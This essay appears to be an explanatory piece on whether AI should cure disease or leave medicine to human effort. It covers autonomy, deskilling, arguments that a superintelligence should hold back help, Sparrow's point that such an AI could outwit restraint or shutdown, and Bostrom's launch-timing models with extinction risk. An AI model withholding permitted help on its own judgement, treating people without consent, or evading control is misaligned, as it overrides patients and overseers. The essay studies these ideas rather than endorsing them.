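# Should AI cure our illnesses for us or leave medicine to human effort, and who should decide?

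## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) already helps doctors diagnose illness and write their notes. If later systems can cure diseases that people cannot, patients, doctors and governments will have to decide how much of medicine to hand over to AI and who has the right to make that choice. The question belongs partly to medical ethics, which deals with what doctors may do to patients, and partly to political philosophy, which deals with who may hold power over whom.

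Suppose an AI can either cure a fatal disease next year or help human researchers, who will find the cure themselves in fifteen years and understand how they did it. The disease kills 100,000 people a year, and either cure would reach every patient at once. If the AI only helps, 1.4 million more people die, but the work produces a generation of scientists who can take on the next disease without AI.

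One way to avoid the choice is to let the AI cure the disease next year and teach people the science afterwards. That might work if enough people would spend years learning how to cure a disease that the AI had already cured, and if someone would pay them to.

### Discovering, delivering and deciding

"Curing people on their behalf" combines three activities. Discovering a treatment is research, such as finding the cause of a disease or designing and testing a drug. Delivering the treatment is clinical work, such as examining, prescribing and operating. Deciding whether a particular person receives it means exercising authority over that person's body. This authority requires no medical skill, so a patient who knows no biology can refuse an operation that an expert surgeon recommends.

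An AI could take over discovery, delivery or the decision without taking over the other two. The table groups discovery and delivery as "the work" and contrasts them with the decision.

| | People decide | An AI decides |
|---|---|---|
| **People do the work** | A surgeon operates on a patient who has agreed to the operation. | Software picks which patients get a scarce treatment, and human doctors give it to them. |
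| **An AI does the work** | An AI designs a drug and a robot injects it, but only into patients who ask for it. | An AI designs a cure and releases it without asking anyone. |

Either AI or people can do the medical work, and either can make the decisions, in any combination, so worries about lost skill and lost control need separate arguments. Patients who ask for a robot's injection can still refuse it, though human skill in pharmacology may decline. Doctors who carry out software's choices stay in practice but no longer decide on the treatment. "People decide" is also ambiguous, because patients, doctors, regulators and voters are all people, and a government can force a treatment on its citizens even if human scientists invented it without any AI.

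### Autonomy, consent and paternalism

Autonomy is a person's ability and right to direct their own life, including what happens to their body. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on advanced AI, this ability requires authenticity and agency. Authenticity means that a person's values are their own and not the product of manipulation, and agency means having the freedom and opportunity to act on them. Competence, the capacity to understand and plan, supports both. On this account, an AI could damage a patient's autonomy by giving them misleading information, even if it never forced a treatment on them.

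Medicine protects autonomy mainly through informed consent, which is agreement to treatment by someone who is able to decide, understands the proposal and is free to refuse. Each condition can fail without the others. For example, an unconscious patient cannot decide, and a patient whose doctor conceals the prognosis does not understand the proposal. AI makes understanding somewhat harder, since it might find a cure whose workings no human can explain. But patients already take drugs without understanding their chemistry. They need to know the likely benefit, the risks and the alternatives, and someone they have reason to trust must have checked those.

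The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* calls an act paternalistic if it meets three conditions: it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, the person has not consented to it, and whoever does it acts only because they believe it will benefit that person. An act can meet the second condition even if the person never objects. An AI that cured the whole population overnight without telling anyone would meet it, even if everyone woke up pleased, because nobody would have consented. The third condition excludes a quarantine imposed to protect the neighbours, whether or not the quarantine is right.

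The English philosopher John Stuart Mill made the classic case against paternalism in *On Liberty* (1859). His harm principle permits society to use power over an adult against their will only to prevent harm to others. Society may argue with, persuade or plead with a person for their own good, but may not compel them. Mill wrote, "Over himself, over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign." In medicine, the principle is hardest to apply to infectious disease, because an untreated patient can harm others.

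Mill restricted the principle to people with mature faculties, which excludes children. He also excluded whole societies he considered backward, where he thought despotism was legitimate if it aimed to improve them and succeeded. Few readers would defend that exemption now, but it matters for AI because a system far more capable than any human could apply the same reasoning to everybody.

Philosophers who allow some paternalism disagree about how much. In Mill's example, a man is about to step onto a damaged bridge. A soft paternalist would hold him back only long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, and would let him go on if he does. A hard paternalist thinks it may sometimes be right to stop him even then. The same disagreement arises when a patient refuses a cure. If she believes that the injection contains a tracking device, a soft paternalist may delay matters to correct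 her. If she understands the injection and refuses it on religious grounds, a soft paternalist must accept her refusal, but a hard paternalist might still override it.

A good enough cure would settle this question only if health is all there is to a person's good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a person's good may also include making their own decisions. If it does, whether a cure given without consent leaves someone better off is partly a question about values that no medical measurement can answer.

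### Medical capability and how people lose it

Medical capability is what people can do about disease without the AI, through their knowledge, practical skill, research, training and institutions. The definition excludes the AI's help because good results with a machine can hide poor unaided ability. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) cites a study by Bastani and colleagues in which learners with unrestricted AI did better during practice but worse once they lost it. The study was of formal instruction, and nobody has established the same effect for AI that supports doctors' decisions.

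Deskilling is the loss of a skill someone already had, because a machine now does all or part of the task. For example, a cardiologist who once read heart tracings fluently but has spent ten years accepting the software's reading might miss an abnormality when the software fails. Researchers have looked for this effect in doctors who perform colonoscopies, but the evidence is still limited.

Never-skilling occurs when trainees fail to acquire a skill because a machine did the task while they were learning. A junior doctor who always sees the AI's diagnosis before she examines the patient may never learn to list the possible diagnoses herself. Greengrass argues that this can also happen to senior doctors when they meet a rare condition for the first time and the AI supplies the answer before they have worked at it. A single test may not distinguish a doctor who forgot a skill from one who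 never had it. He proposes retraining them to tell the difference, since the one who forgot should relearn faster. This prediction comes from research on memory and still needs testing in doctors.

Dependence is reliance on help whose withdrawal would cause serious harm because no workable substitute is ready. It need not involve any loss of skill. If a rural hospital that has never employed a radiologist starts using an AI to read its X-rays, its staff lose no skills and the hospital is better off than before, but patients will suffer if the supplier switches the system off. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes overreliance, such as a doctor accepting one wrong diagnosis, from overdependence, a lasting habit of substituting the machine for one's own judgement. Both differ from dependence as used here, which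 is defined by the lack of a fallback.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses "enfeeblement" to mean a society's loss of the knowledge needed to run its own civilisation. In medicine, this would be a world in which AI has designed every drug for two generations and no university can still teach drug design. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, use the word more loosely, for people's growing dependence on AI for mental work they once did themselves. Russell's narrower meaning is more useful for medicine, because a country may depend heavily on AI and still employ enough people who could rebuild what it lost.

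Losing a skill does not always matter much. Ibrahim and colleagues consider the argument that calculators did little damage by slowing people's mental arithmetic, because calculators are very reliable, the skill is narrow and mistakes usually do little harm. At least two of those conditions do not hold for diagnosis. Relying on AI may also bring gains to weigh against the losses. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* describes doctors who leave data extraction to AI and have more attention for difficult judgements and for talking to patients.

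Autonomy also depends partly on capability. A patient who wants to refuse an AI's treatment needs someone else who can treat her. If human doctors have lost the skill, she still has the right to refuse, but using it means going without treatment.

### What people think an AI should do

Some people want AI to cure disease as fast as possible because patients die while waiting for cures. Unlike the loss of a skill, which people can relearn, those deaths can't be reversed. This view concerns how fast cures are discovered and delivered. It doesn't require treating people who refuse, so its supporters can fully accept Mill's harm principle.

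Others want AI to help in ways that build human ability. Greengrass's rule is that diagnostic software should give doctors enough support for safe care but leave them the work that keeps their skills growing, for instance by asking for their provisional diagnoses before showing its own. Laurah Turner, who oversees AI at the University of Cincinnati's medical college, told Cottingham (2026), in *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education*, that she sees deskilling where AI replaces mental effort and hints of improvement where it demands effort. The evidence is slight so far, and Greengrass presents his scheme as hypotheses. Supporters of this view also need to explain what should happen to the patient being treated when software that teaches the doctor is slower than software that doesn't.

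A third group wants AI to hold back wherever human effort has value in itself. Mill partly supports them, since he thought a person's own way of laying out their life is best because it is their own, even if it is not the best in itself. Grey and Segerie describe a future in which people are safe and comfortable but have lost their sense of purpose, because machines do everything meaningful better. Artificial limits on AI might preserve a role for people, but Grey and Segerie question whether a purpose preserved that way would satisfy anyone. The view is harder to defend in medicine, because a researcher who switches off the computer to keep the satisfaction of the search leaves other people sick, whereas a chess player who switches it off harms nobody.

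Leaving the choice to each patient follows naturally from Mill, and from the Kantian view that overriding an adult's decision treats that adult as a mere means to their own good. This approach gives no direct guidance for infants or unconscious patients. It also has trouble accounting for the combined effect of many patients' choices. A million patients may each sensibly choose the AI over the human doctor and together eliminate the option of a human doctor, without any of them having chosen that outcome.

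Collective decision can deal with that, since research budgets, medical licences and training places are already public business. One defence of it is contractualism, which holds that interference is justified if everyone would agree to it given suitable knowledge and motives. Real votes don't require everyone's agreement, and Mill warned of the tyranny of the majority, in which "self-government" in practice means the government of each by all the rest. A majority may fund or ban an AI cure, but that does not give it the right to force the cure on people who voted against it.

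These views are partly compatible because they answer two different questions. Speed, teaching and restraint concern how the work should be done, while patient choice and collective decision concern who has authority over it. Someone can consistently want the fastest possible cure, a public decision about which AI systems to license, and an absolute right for each adult to say no.

### AI in medicine in 2026

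For now, AI in medicine mostly assists. Cottingham reports that doctors use "ambient scribes", which process their conversations with patients, and applications that help with clinical decisions. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* adds billing and scheduling to the list, and places most current medical AI closer to helping clinicians than to replacing them. AI has shown more ability in tests than this role requires. Greengrass cites experiments by Brodeur and colleagues in which a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, outperformed doctors on several diagnosis and management tasks, including a blinded second opinion on emergency cases. He also cites randomised studies in which access to a strong model did not reliably improve doctors' decisions. Uptake varies enormously between countries, according to Bengio and colleagues. None of these systems cures a disease by itself, and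 AI does not generally treat patients on its own authority, though Utah's experiment with AI prescribing is a disputed exception.

### Four questions for any case

Disputes about a particular system tend to mix skill, safety, consent and power. Four questions pull them apart.

1. Who does the medical work? The answer may differ for discovery and for delivery.
2. What ability do people gain or lose? The test is what they can do with the AI switched off, and it covers skills that trainees never acquire.
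3. Who can refuse? A right to refuse is worth little to a patient whose only alternative is no care at all.
4. Who decided? It may have been the patient, a doctor, a company, a regulator, a legislature or the AI, and the people who bear the consequences may have had no say.

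## Whether a superintelligence that could cure every disease should hold back

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every intellectual task. None exists today, but writers on AI have long argued about how one should treat people, and some think that even a kind one should sometimes refuse to help. Most of their examples come from ordinary life, where people who go without help lose time or money. The arguments need to be checked again for medicine, because patients who go without help can die.

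Suppose a benevolent superintelligence could safely cure every disease. Any reason for it to hold back must then come from the other effects its help would have on people, such as on their motives, skills or freedom.

### Help that makes effort pointless

The American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives one reason for a superintelligence to hold back in his essay "Free to Optimize" (2009). He observes that human helpers always leave part of the outcome to the person they help. A friend who finds someone a job cannot foresee everything that follows from it, so the rest of that person's career still depends on what they do. A superintelligence might foresee nearly all of it and arrange it in advance.

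Yudkowsky thinks help from a superintelligence could do harm in two ways. It could make things turn out well whatever people do, so that their choices no longer affect the outcome. It could also remove their motive to try, because people who are sure of a rescue may stop making an effort, as some heirs to large trust funds do. Either harm can happen without the other. If an AI rescues people in secret, they keep trying even though their effort makes no difference. People who wrongly count on a rescue stop trying when their effort would still have mattered.

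Yudkowsky rejects the idea of preserving people's motivation by having an AI deny that it would ever step in and then secretly step in anyway. People want to steer their own lives, and an AI that only made them believe they were doing so would not give them what they want.

In his main example, an AI has the goal that a certain person should make at least $1,000,000. It forecasts from its knowledge of her mind and circumstances that she will make $999,750 on her own. It gives her $250 and leaves, and she goes on to earn the rest.

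Measured in dollars, she did 99.975% of the work. But the AI gave her $250 because it forecast that she would earn $999,750, and it wanted her to end up with $1,000,000. If it had forecast that she would earn $600,000, it would have given her $400,000, and if it had forecast that she would do nothing, it would have given her the whole million. A different AI gives her $1,000,000 whatever it expects her to earn. That gift is 4,000 times as large, but with it, every dollar she earns adds a dollar to what she has.

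| What she would earn on her own | Total with the top-up | Total with the outright gift |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $600,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,600,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

If *e* is what she earns, the top-up brings her total to *e* + (1,000,000 − *e*), which is $1,000,000 for any *e* up to the target. With the outright gift, her total is 1,000,000 + *e*, so every dollar she earns still adds to it. This is why the outright gift, though larger, may interfere less with her life.

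Yudkowsky himself raises the obvious objection that the AI handed over $250 and left, so if she had then stopped working she would have had only $250. But the AI had already predicted whether she would stop, and it would have given more to someone inclined to stop. The disagreement resembles Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory in which a reliable forecaster has already put a large sum in a closed box only if it predicted that the player would leave a small sum on the table. Some people take both because the money is already in place, while others leave the small sum because players who do that end up rich.

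Yudkowsky complicates this by supposing that the second AI gave her $1,000,000 because it had forecast her earnings and wanted her to end up with exactly $1,999,750. The AI would be doing the same thing as before, but her total would again be fixed in advance. So whether an AI interferes depends on more than its gift. A commenter on the essay suggested the simpler test of asking what the AI would have done if she had worked more or less.

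The same arithmetic works for years of life, but here keeping effort worthwhile can mean that some people die sooner, whereas in the money example the outright gift leaves nobody poorer. If an AI brought everyone to the age of 90 by repairing exactly as much damage as each person's habits cause, a man who exercises and would have died at 89 would gain one year, and a heavy drinker who would have died at 55 would gain 35. Exercise would no longer lengthen anybody's life. A drug that added 20 years to every life would take the man who exercises to 109 and the drinker to 75. Habits would still matter, but the drinker would die 15 years sooner than with the repairs.

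### Why curing cancer is different

In "Free to Optimize", Yudkowsky makes an exception for curing cancer. He writes that if he were trying to cure it, he would not care how he did it, or whether he or the AI did it, as long as somebody did. He contrasts this with goals where the journey is part of what a person wants, such as making one's own way in life. His argument therefore does not support leaving the cure for cancer to human scientists.

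The exception covers only discovering a cure. Someone may not care who invented a drug but still care very much whether anyone asks their permission before injecting them with it.

Yudkowsky suggests that a superintelligence should improve the rules of the world and otherwise leave people alone. He thinks that if anything like a god existed, people would pray to it. Nobody prays to gravity to spare an aeroplane, because gravity makes no exceptions, so engineers learn how it works and use it. He took the idea from courts that follow precedent, which gives people a predictable setting for their own plans, though he admits that modern law does badly by this standard because no one person can know all of it. In an earlier post, *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), he described a superintelligence that sets up better rules, fades into the background and finally vanishes when people no longer need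 it.

Applied to medicine, the suggestion restricts how an AI cures people but not how many it cures. A vaccine that every pharmacy stocks is like a rule, since people know what it does and can plan around it. An AI that watches everybody and quietly removes a tumour whenever it forecasts a death might save the same people, but it would be meddling in the way Yudkowsky wants to avoid.

Rules can leave gaps, though. A child may have a mutation that nobody has had before, and no general improvement to human biology would help her. If the AI refused to make an exception, it would let her die for the sake of predictability. The best solution is probably a better rule. "Anyone who asks will get treatment" is stable and easy to understand, and it covers rare diseases as well as common ones.

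### Hick on hardship, and the patient who pays for it

Theologians have long faced a version of this question, because they have to explain why a God who could abolish suffering has not done so. The philosopher of religion John Hick (1963) answered in *The Problem of Evil* that God made the world as a place of "soul-making", in which free but immature beings grow by dealing with real difficulties. In Hick's view, God was not trying to keep people comfortable, as a man building a cage for a pet might be.

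Hick asks his readers to imagine a world without pain. A murderer's bullets would melt into air and a falling climber would float to the ground. Nature would have to work by "special providences" that varied from case to case, so there would be no lasting laws for science to discover. Courage would be pointless without danger, and people couldn't be generous because nobody would be in need.

Hick's view is close to Yudkowsky's preference for rules over rescue, but Yudkowsky wants better rules than the ones we have, while Hick was defending a world that already contained smallpox and cancer. Hemmingsen (2019), in *Soul-making and social progress*, argues that Hick is committed to the odd conclusion that if people need adversity such as sickness to develop the best kind of virtue, we ought not to eliminate disease entirely even if we could. A superintelligence that agreed with Hick would have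 to work out how much disease is good for us and leave that much uncured. Hemmingsen also points out that a lot of suffering seems to work against moral growth.

The view depends on the claim that virtue a person has earned is worth more than virtue they were born with. Hemmingsen accepts this for the sake of argument but notes that Hick offers no proof. Hick called it a basic value judgement that he could only hope others would share. Many people probably share it, at least about their own lives, but it is much harder to accept as a reason for leaving someone else ill.

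Hick concedes that hardship sometimes makes people resentful and destroys their character. He therefore thinks soul-making has to continue after death, where some future good will be great enough to justify what people went through. An AI cannot offer anything like that. A two-year-old who dies of leukaemia does not become braver, and if her parents or doctors do, they benefit from her suffering and death.

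Philosophers of religion have a principle for when God would hold back from preventing suffering, called theodical individualism. As Gellman reports it in *On God, Suffering, and Theodical Individualism*, God permits undeserved and involuntary human suffering only if it ultimately produces a net benefit for the sufferer. Mawson, in *Theodical Individualism*, gives reasons to think the principle is mistaken. Maitzen, in *On Gellman's Attempted Rescue*, argues that traditional theism would release us from the duty to prevent horrific suffering by innocent people even when we easily can. If every sufferer ultimately benefits, it is hard to see why anyone should intervene. A superintelligence could not justify holding back this way, because it has no way to compensate people who die.

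The case for leaving medical research to humans has the same problem. Finding a cure is a great achievement, and a scientist who has spent 20 years looking for one may reasonably feel she has lost something if an AI finds it first. She may give up her own comfort for her work or refuse the AI's help with her own illness, but she has no right to sacrifice years of other people's lives.

The scientist who wants the AI to hold back faces a further problem, because much of the value of her achievement comes from the patients' need. If the AI cured everyone but kept its answer from her, she could still work out the cure herself, and it would be a clever piece of biology. If that wouldn't satisfy her, she wants people to need her cure. She could be proud of curing sick people without wanting anyone to stay sick so that she can cure them.

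Supporters of human effort could reply that everyone, including patients, benefits from a society that does its own science. That is true of patients who live long enough, but a woman with a year to live gets very little from a research tradition that will flourish in 2060. Supporters could also say that some patients would agree to wait. A man with a mild rash might prefer taking part in a human trial to being cured tomorrow. He can make that choice for himself, but not for a man with pancreatic cancer.

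The value of achievement is a good reason for an AI to hold back when the person making the effort also bears the consequences. Somebody might prefer to quit smoking by willpower, or to regain their fitness after an injury through training, and an AI could respect that by waiting until they asked for help. But such cases are a small part of medicine, because hardly anyone wants to overcome an illness like appendicitis by their own efforts.

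### Shoelaces and the capacity to care

Stuart Russell, who uses "enfeeblement" to describe a society that has lost the knowledge to run itself, thinks a well-designed AI would sometimes refuse to help. In the 80,000 Hours interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, he compared it to a parent who at some point stops tying a child's shoelaces. He argues that the machine's only purpose is to realise human preferences, and that people do not, in the long run, want to depend on machines so much that they lose their abilities and autonomy. A machine that served their preferences properly would therefore leave them some things to do.

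The underlying worry is that a whole culture could lose its motive to learn. Russell estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent, and they did it because otherwise everything would have fallen apart. He suspects that grades, praise and Nobel prizes reward that learning mostly because the skills were useful, and that the habit of learning might decay very quickly once machines made the skills unnecessary. He recommends E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops" as a picture of the result. In the story, a machine looks after everyone and people do little except give and listen to lectures.

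The shoelace comparison works because the child who struggles is also the one who learns, and at worst she is late for school. With disease, the person who learns is usually a doctor or scientist, while the patient waits. Russell does not suggest denying a sick person treatment so that people can learn, and his principle can explain why. A machine that served people's preferences would have to weigh the patient's wish to live against society's wish to stay competent.

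Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, thinks Russell has found a real danger but misidentified what is most at risk. Russell fears that people will become "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines" because they have lost knowledge and autonomy. Rousse thinks the deeper loss would be the capacity to care, that is, to find that anything matters. He does not mean affection or kindness, since a drug cartel cares about its operation in this sense. He adds that caring ethically requires further constraints, such as respect for other people's autonomy.

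Rousse divides care into four skills that people can practise or lose:

- Receptivity is being moved by something before calculating whether it is useful, as in falling in love.
- Articulation is putting a vague unease into words that others can act on. Rousse's example is the phrase "sexual harassment", which helped women to organise against treatment they already knew was wrong.
- Commitment under uncertainty is staking oneself on a project or a person without a guarantee.
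- Coordination is making requests and promises, and repairing things when someone breaks a promise.

An AI that always picks the best option, writes people's messages for them and manages their obligations could take away their chances to practise doing these things themselves. Rousse's argument is philosophical, and he doesn't measure how fast the skills fade, but it seems plausible that someone who has never had to make a difficult apology would be bad at it.

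Rousse's argument bears more directly on an AI that tells a family their mother is dying, or that writes the family's replies, than on one that stops her from dying. Curing disease would remove one of the main occasions on which people look after one another, but caring about a sick friend includes wanting her to get well. Anyone who wanted her to stay ill so that they could go on nursing her would have stopped caring about her. Rousse says that there is always more to do for as long as a person cares about something. Her friends would still have things to do for her after the cure, since she will have a job to worry about and children to bring up.

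### Keeping skills in case the AI fails

The discussion so far has been about an AI that works perfectly. If it might break down, or its owner might switch it off, losing human medical skill threatens patients directly, since they would die while people relearned medicine. The objection about who bears the burden does not apply to this reason for protecting human skill, because patients benefit from that protection too.

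The risk that the AI will fail after people have lost their medical skills does not show that it should hold back. Suppose a disease would kill *D* people a year without the AI's cure, and the AI has a probability *p* of failing permanently in any given year. People would need *t* years to replace the cure if they had kept their skills, and *T* years if they had lost them. If the AI holds back for a year, *D* people die. If it fails that year, the preserved skills save *D* × (*T* − *t*) lives, so on average they save *p* × *D* × (*T* − *t*). Holding back therefore saves more lives than it loses only if *p* × (*T* − *t*) is greater than 1.

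In an invented, fairly pessimistic example, the AI has a 1% chance of failing each year, and people would need 30 years to replace the cure if they had lost their medical skills but only 5 if they had kept them. Holding back then saves 0.01 × 25, or 0.25, lives for each life lost, so four people die for each one saved. The number of people the disease kills doesn't change this ratio, because *D* appears on both sides. Holding back would do better if failure were much more likely, or if losing the AI would also make the food supply collapse. In the second case, though, training farmers would make more sense than leaving cancer untreated.

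A safeguard that sacrifices less is to let the AI cure people and pay a reserve of scientists and doctors to stay in practice without it. Airline pilots already rehearse engine failures in simulators, although most will never have one. Russell's worry about motive still applies, since a lifetime of preparing for an emergency that may never come might not attract the best students. Governments could partly address this through pay and status. The size of the reserve would depend on how quickly doctors lose their skills, which nobody knows very well.

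The insurance would also need the AI's cooperation, because a reserve can learn from a cure only if the AI explains how it works, as far as anyone can follow it. That is a good reason to demand explanations, but a weak one for refusing a working cure until the explanation arrives.

### Whether people would still rule themselves

The arguments about self-rule apply even if the AI succeeds. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, imagines an AI that acts in everyone's best interests and makes better decisions than they would. People would then face an unpleasant choice between deciding for themselves, with worse results, and obeying the AI. Krook compares this to a legal conservatorship, in which a judge transfers a person's power to make decisions to a guardian.

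Krook's example is the singer Britney Spears, who was under a conservatorship from 2008 to 2021. Her father controlled her money, work and daily schedule, and had a say in whether she could marry or have children, while she went on performing around the world. She was also allegedly made to keep a contraceptive device she did not want. Krook thinks the case shows how disempowering it is for a person to have someone else make all their decisions, even in their own interest. It is an imperfect example of benevolent control, because her supporters doubted that the conservatorship served her interests at all.

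Still, the comparison is useful for medicine, because a conservatorship takes away a person's right to decide, whoever does the medical work. An AI that offers a cure and accepts a refusal is no more a guardian than a surgeon is. It would become one if it treated people without asking, or if it controlled what they ate and where they went to keep them well. Krook also gives an example of such control, a self-driving car that refuses to take its owner to a friend's birthday party because it is raining.

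Krook goes further and claims that no reward can make up for the loss of autonomy. This seems too strong as a general rule. People give up control while under anaesthetic for an operation, and most think it is worth it. Disease also takes autonomy away. A man with advanced dementia cannot direct his own life, and if nothing can compensate for that loss, the AI has a powerful reason to offer him a cure as early as possible.

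It also matters whose autonomy is at stake. The Cambridge philosophers Price and Vold consider an AI that allocates resources in a health system more fairly and efficiently than people can. Patients and taxpayers would gain, while senior doctors would lose some discretion. Price and Vold worry about machines that curtail human choices, but point out that losing the freedom to behave badly is not always bad. A doctor's freedom to favour some patients over others deserves less protection than a patient's freedom to refuse an operation.

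The philosopher Robert Sparrow's argument in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023) applies even if the AI never controls anybody's life. He uses Philip Pettit's idea of freedom as non-domination, on which a person is unfree if someone else can interfere in their choices without having to consider what that person sees as their own interests, even if that power is never used. For example, a kind owner's dog may roam the house, but only as long as the owner allows it.

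Pettit thinks people can be subject to a government's power and still be free if they can contest what it does and, if necessary, stop it. Sparrow thinks people would not have this control over a superintelligence. Even if it consulted them and did only what they asked, they could not stop it if it changed its mind, because it could outwit any attempt to restrain it. He thinks it would have to be unable to harm anyone, not just guaranteed never to want to, and he doubts that people could build such a limit into something so much cleverer than they are.

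On a more common view of freedom, a patient who asks for a cure and gets it is free, and the AI's unused powers do not change that. Sparrow replies that people who live at the mercy of someone powerful have to keep pleasing them, as many employees know from experience. This is persuasive about bosses, who do use their power. It is less clear that a patient should prefer cancer to a cure from a machine that could hurt her but never would. Sparrow also concedes that in some circumstances people ought to accept becoming an AI's pets.

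His argument is about whether to build a superintelligence, and he concludes that researchers should reconsider working on AI at all. Once a superintelligence existed, withholding its cures would not make people any freer. The AI would have the same power over them, and more of them would be ill. An AI that could design drugs but could not resist being switched off would avoid his objection, and people who want both cures and freedom have good reason to prefer that kind.

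Anyone who still wants a superintelligence to hold back has to say who would instruct it to. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky says he likes the idea of an AI that fades into the background, but that he must not program this preference into one, because its values should come from what humanity as a whole would support on reflection. The economist Robin Hanson replied that this, too, would be the programmers' own choice, and that many people would see the attempt to impose it as an act of war. A rule that withheld cures for the good of humanity would be open to the same complaint, and the sick would have more reason than most to make it. The rule would take the choice away from patients who want a cure, even though anyone who believes that hardship improves them could decline one if it were offered.

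## The cost in lives of waiting for safer AI

A superintelligence that was certain to be safe might make an excellent doctor, but nobody knows how to build one. A superintelligence whose goals conflicted with ours might kill everyone. Further research could make that less likely, so even someone who sees no value in leaving medicine to human effort may have a reason to wait for the AI's cures. But people who are ill now would die while the research went on.

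### Risky surgery for a fatal condition

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, best known for warning about human extinction, argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that the wait for safer AI should usually be short. He compares building superintelligence to a bypass operation for a patient with severe heart disease, which he thinks is a better comparison than the Russian roulette other writers have used. The operation might kill the patient, but if he refuses it, he faces a small daily risk of death that adds up until he dies anyway.

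Bostrom's simplest model compares launching a superintelligence today with never launching one. People alive now have about 40 years left on average, roughly the difference between global life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30). He supposes that a superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of 20-year-olds there die each year, and someone who faced that risk every year would live about another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

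If *x* is the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises average remaining life when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

For example, launching an AI with a 90% chance of killing everyone would raise average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 140, but the entire gain would come from the 10% chance that people survive.

The general version of the threshold allows for other life spans and for changes in the quality of life:

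*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

A person's yearly risk of death is *m*₀ without superintelligence and *m*₁ after a successful launch, while *q*₀ and *q*₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after the launch. A person with a constant yearly risk *m* lives 1/*m* more years on average, so life without the AI is worth *q*₀/*m*₀ and launching it is worth (1 − *x*) × *q*₁/*m*₁. The threshold is the risk *x* at which these two values are equal.

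Bostrom also considers a modest case in which medicine improves but people still age, so average remaining life rises only from 40 years to 60. If life is no better than before, the threshold is 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. If each year is twice as good, it is about 67%. A gain of just five years would give a threshold of 11%. The argument can therefore justify large risks without thousand-year lives, but it assumes that the only thing lost when everyone dies is the time that people now alive had left.

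### How long to wait

Nobody has to choose between today and never, so Bostrom also asks when a launch would be best. In this version, the risk of catastrophe starts at *p*₀ and safety research removes a fixed fraction *g* of whatever risk remains each year. If *g* is 10%, a 50% risk falls to 45% after one year and to 40.5% after two. With *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), the delay that gives people the most years of life on average is

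*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀ × (*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is now. With the 40-year and 1,400-year life spans, the formula gives these delays:

| Share of the risk removed each year | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
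| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Suppose the risk of dying from the launch is 20% and research removes a tenth of that risk each year. Waiting a year improves everyone's chance of surviving the launch by two percentage points. But in the model 2.5% of people die during that year, and four-fifths of them, or 2% of everyone, would have survived an immediate launch. The gain and the loss are about equal, so there is little reason to wait.

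Long delays make sense only if the initial risk is high and research reduces it at a moderate pace. If research is very fast, the danger is soon gone, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves little. If research removes 1% of the risk a year, the best policy in the model is to launch today, even with a 50% chance that everyone dies (first row of the table).

The best level of risk at which to launch depends on how fast research reduces the risk, not on how high it was at the start. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, it is best to launch when about 19% remains, whether the risk began at 50% or 80%.

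Bostrom also considers that some people care less about benefits the further away they are. Discounting future years at 3% makes the distant centuries count for little, which favours caution. With a 50% initial risk and 10% progress, it raises the best delay from 9.4 years to 11.3. If life after a successful launch would also be twice as good, people would lose more by waiting, and the best delay falls to 6.7 years. However good that life was, the best delay would not fall below about 3.6 years, because people still have to survive the launch to enjoy it.

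He also takes into account that most people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it at once. They value the thousandth extra year less than the tenth. This lengthens the best delay somewhat but does not change the overall pattern.

The timing of a pause matters as well as its length. Before anyone has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any mental work people can do, safety researchers have to study weaker systems and guess what will carry over. Once AGI exists, they can test it directly and use it in their research. Bostrom expects safety work to progress very rapidly for weeks or months, then fairly rapidly for about a year, and then more slowly as the easier problems run out. He therefore recommends an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly to AGI and then pausing before its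 full release, often for a few months or years.

That plan works only if someone can stop at the right moment. Bostrom suggests that the leading company could pause until its rivals catch up, but he estimates that any current lead is only a few months. A longer pause would need cooperation between companies or governments, and he lists many ways that could go wrong, such as development moving to secret military programmes or a temporary pause turning into a permanent ban. Hurrying now is much easier than slowing down later, and anyone who hurried without later slowing down would be taking a larger risk than is optimal in his model.

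### What a year's delay costs

Bostrom writes that 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, which is about 62 million deaths a year (170,000 × 365). Only some of those deaths would result from delaying superintelligence by a year.

Some of the 62 million people who die each year are killed in accidents, wars or murders, which a cure for disease would not prevent. Ordinary medical progress would save others during a one-year delay. A launch that killed everyone would save nobody, so the number of lives lost by waiting must be multiplied by the probability that the launch would succeed. A one-year delay might also hold up treatment by less than a year. If hospitals and drug factories needed three years to prepare, they could do part of that work while they waited for the AI.

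Suppose the AI could prevent 80% of deaths and a launch today would have a 20% chance of killing everyone. A year's delay would then lead to an expected 62 million × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 40 million, deaths that the AI could have prevented. If safety research cut the risk from 20% to 18% in that year, it would save an expected 2% of 8 billion people, or 160 million, which is four times as many as would die because of the delay.

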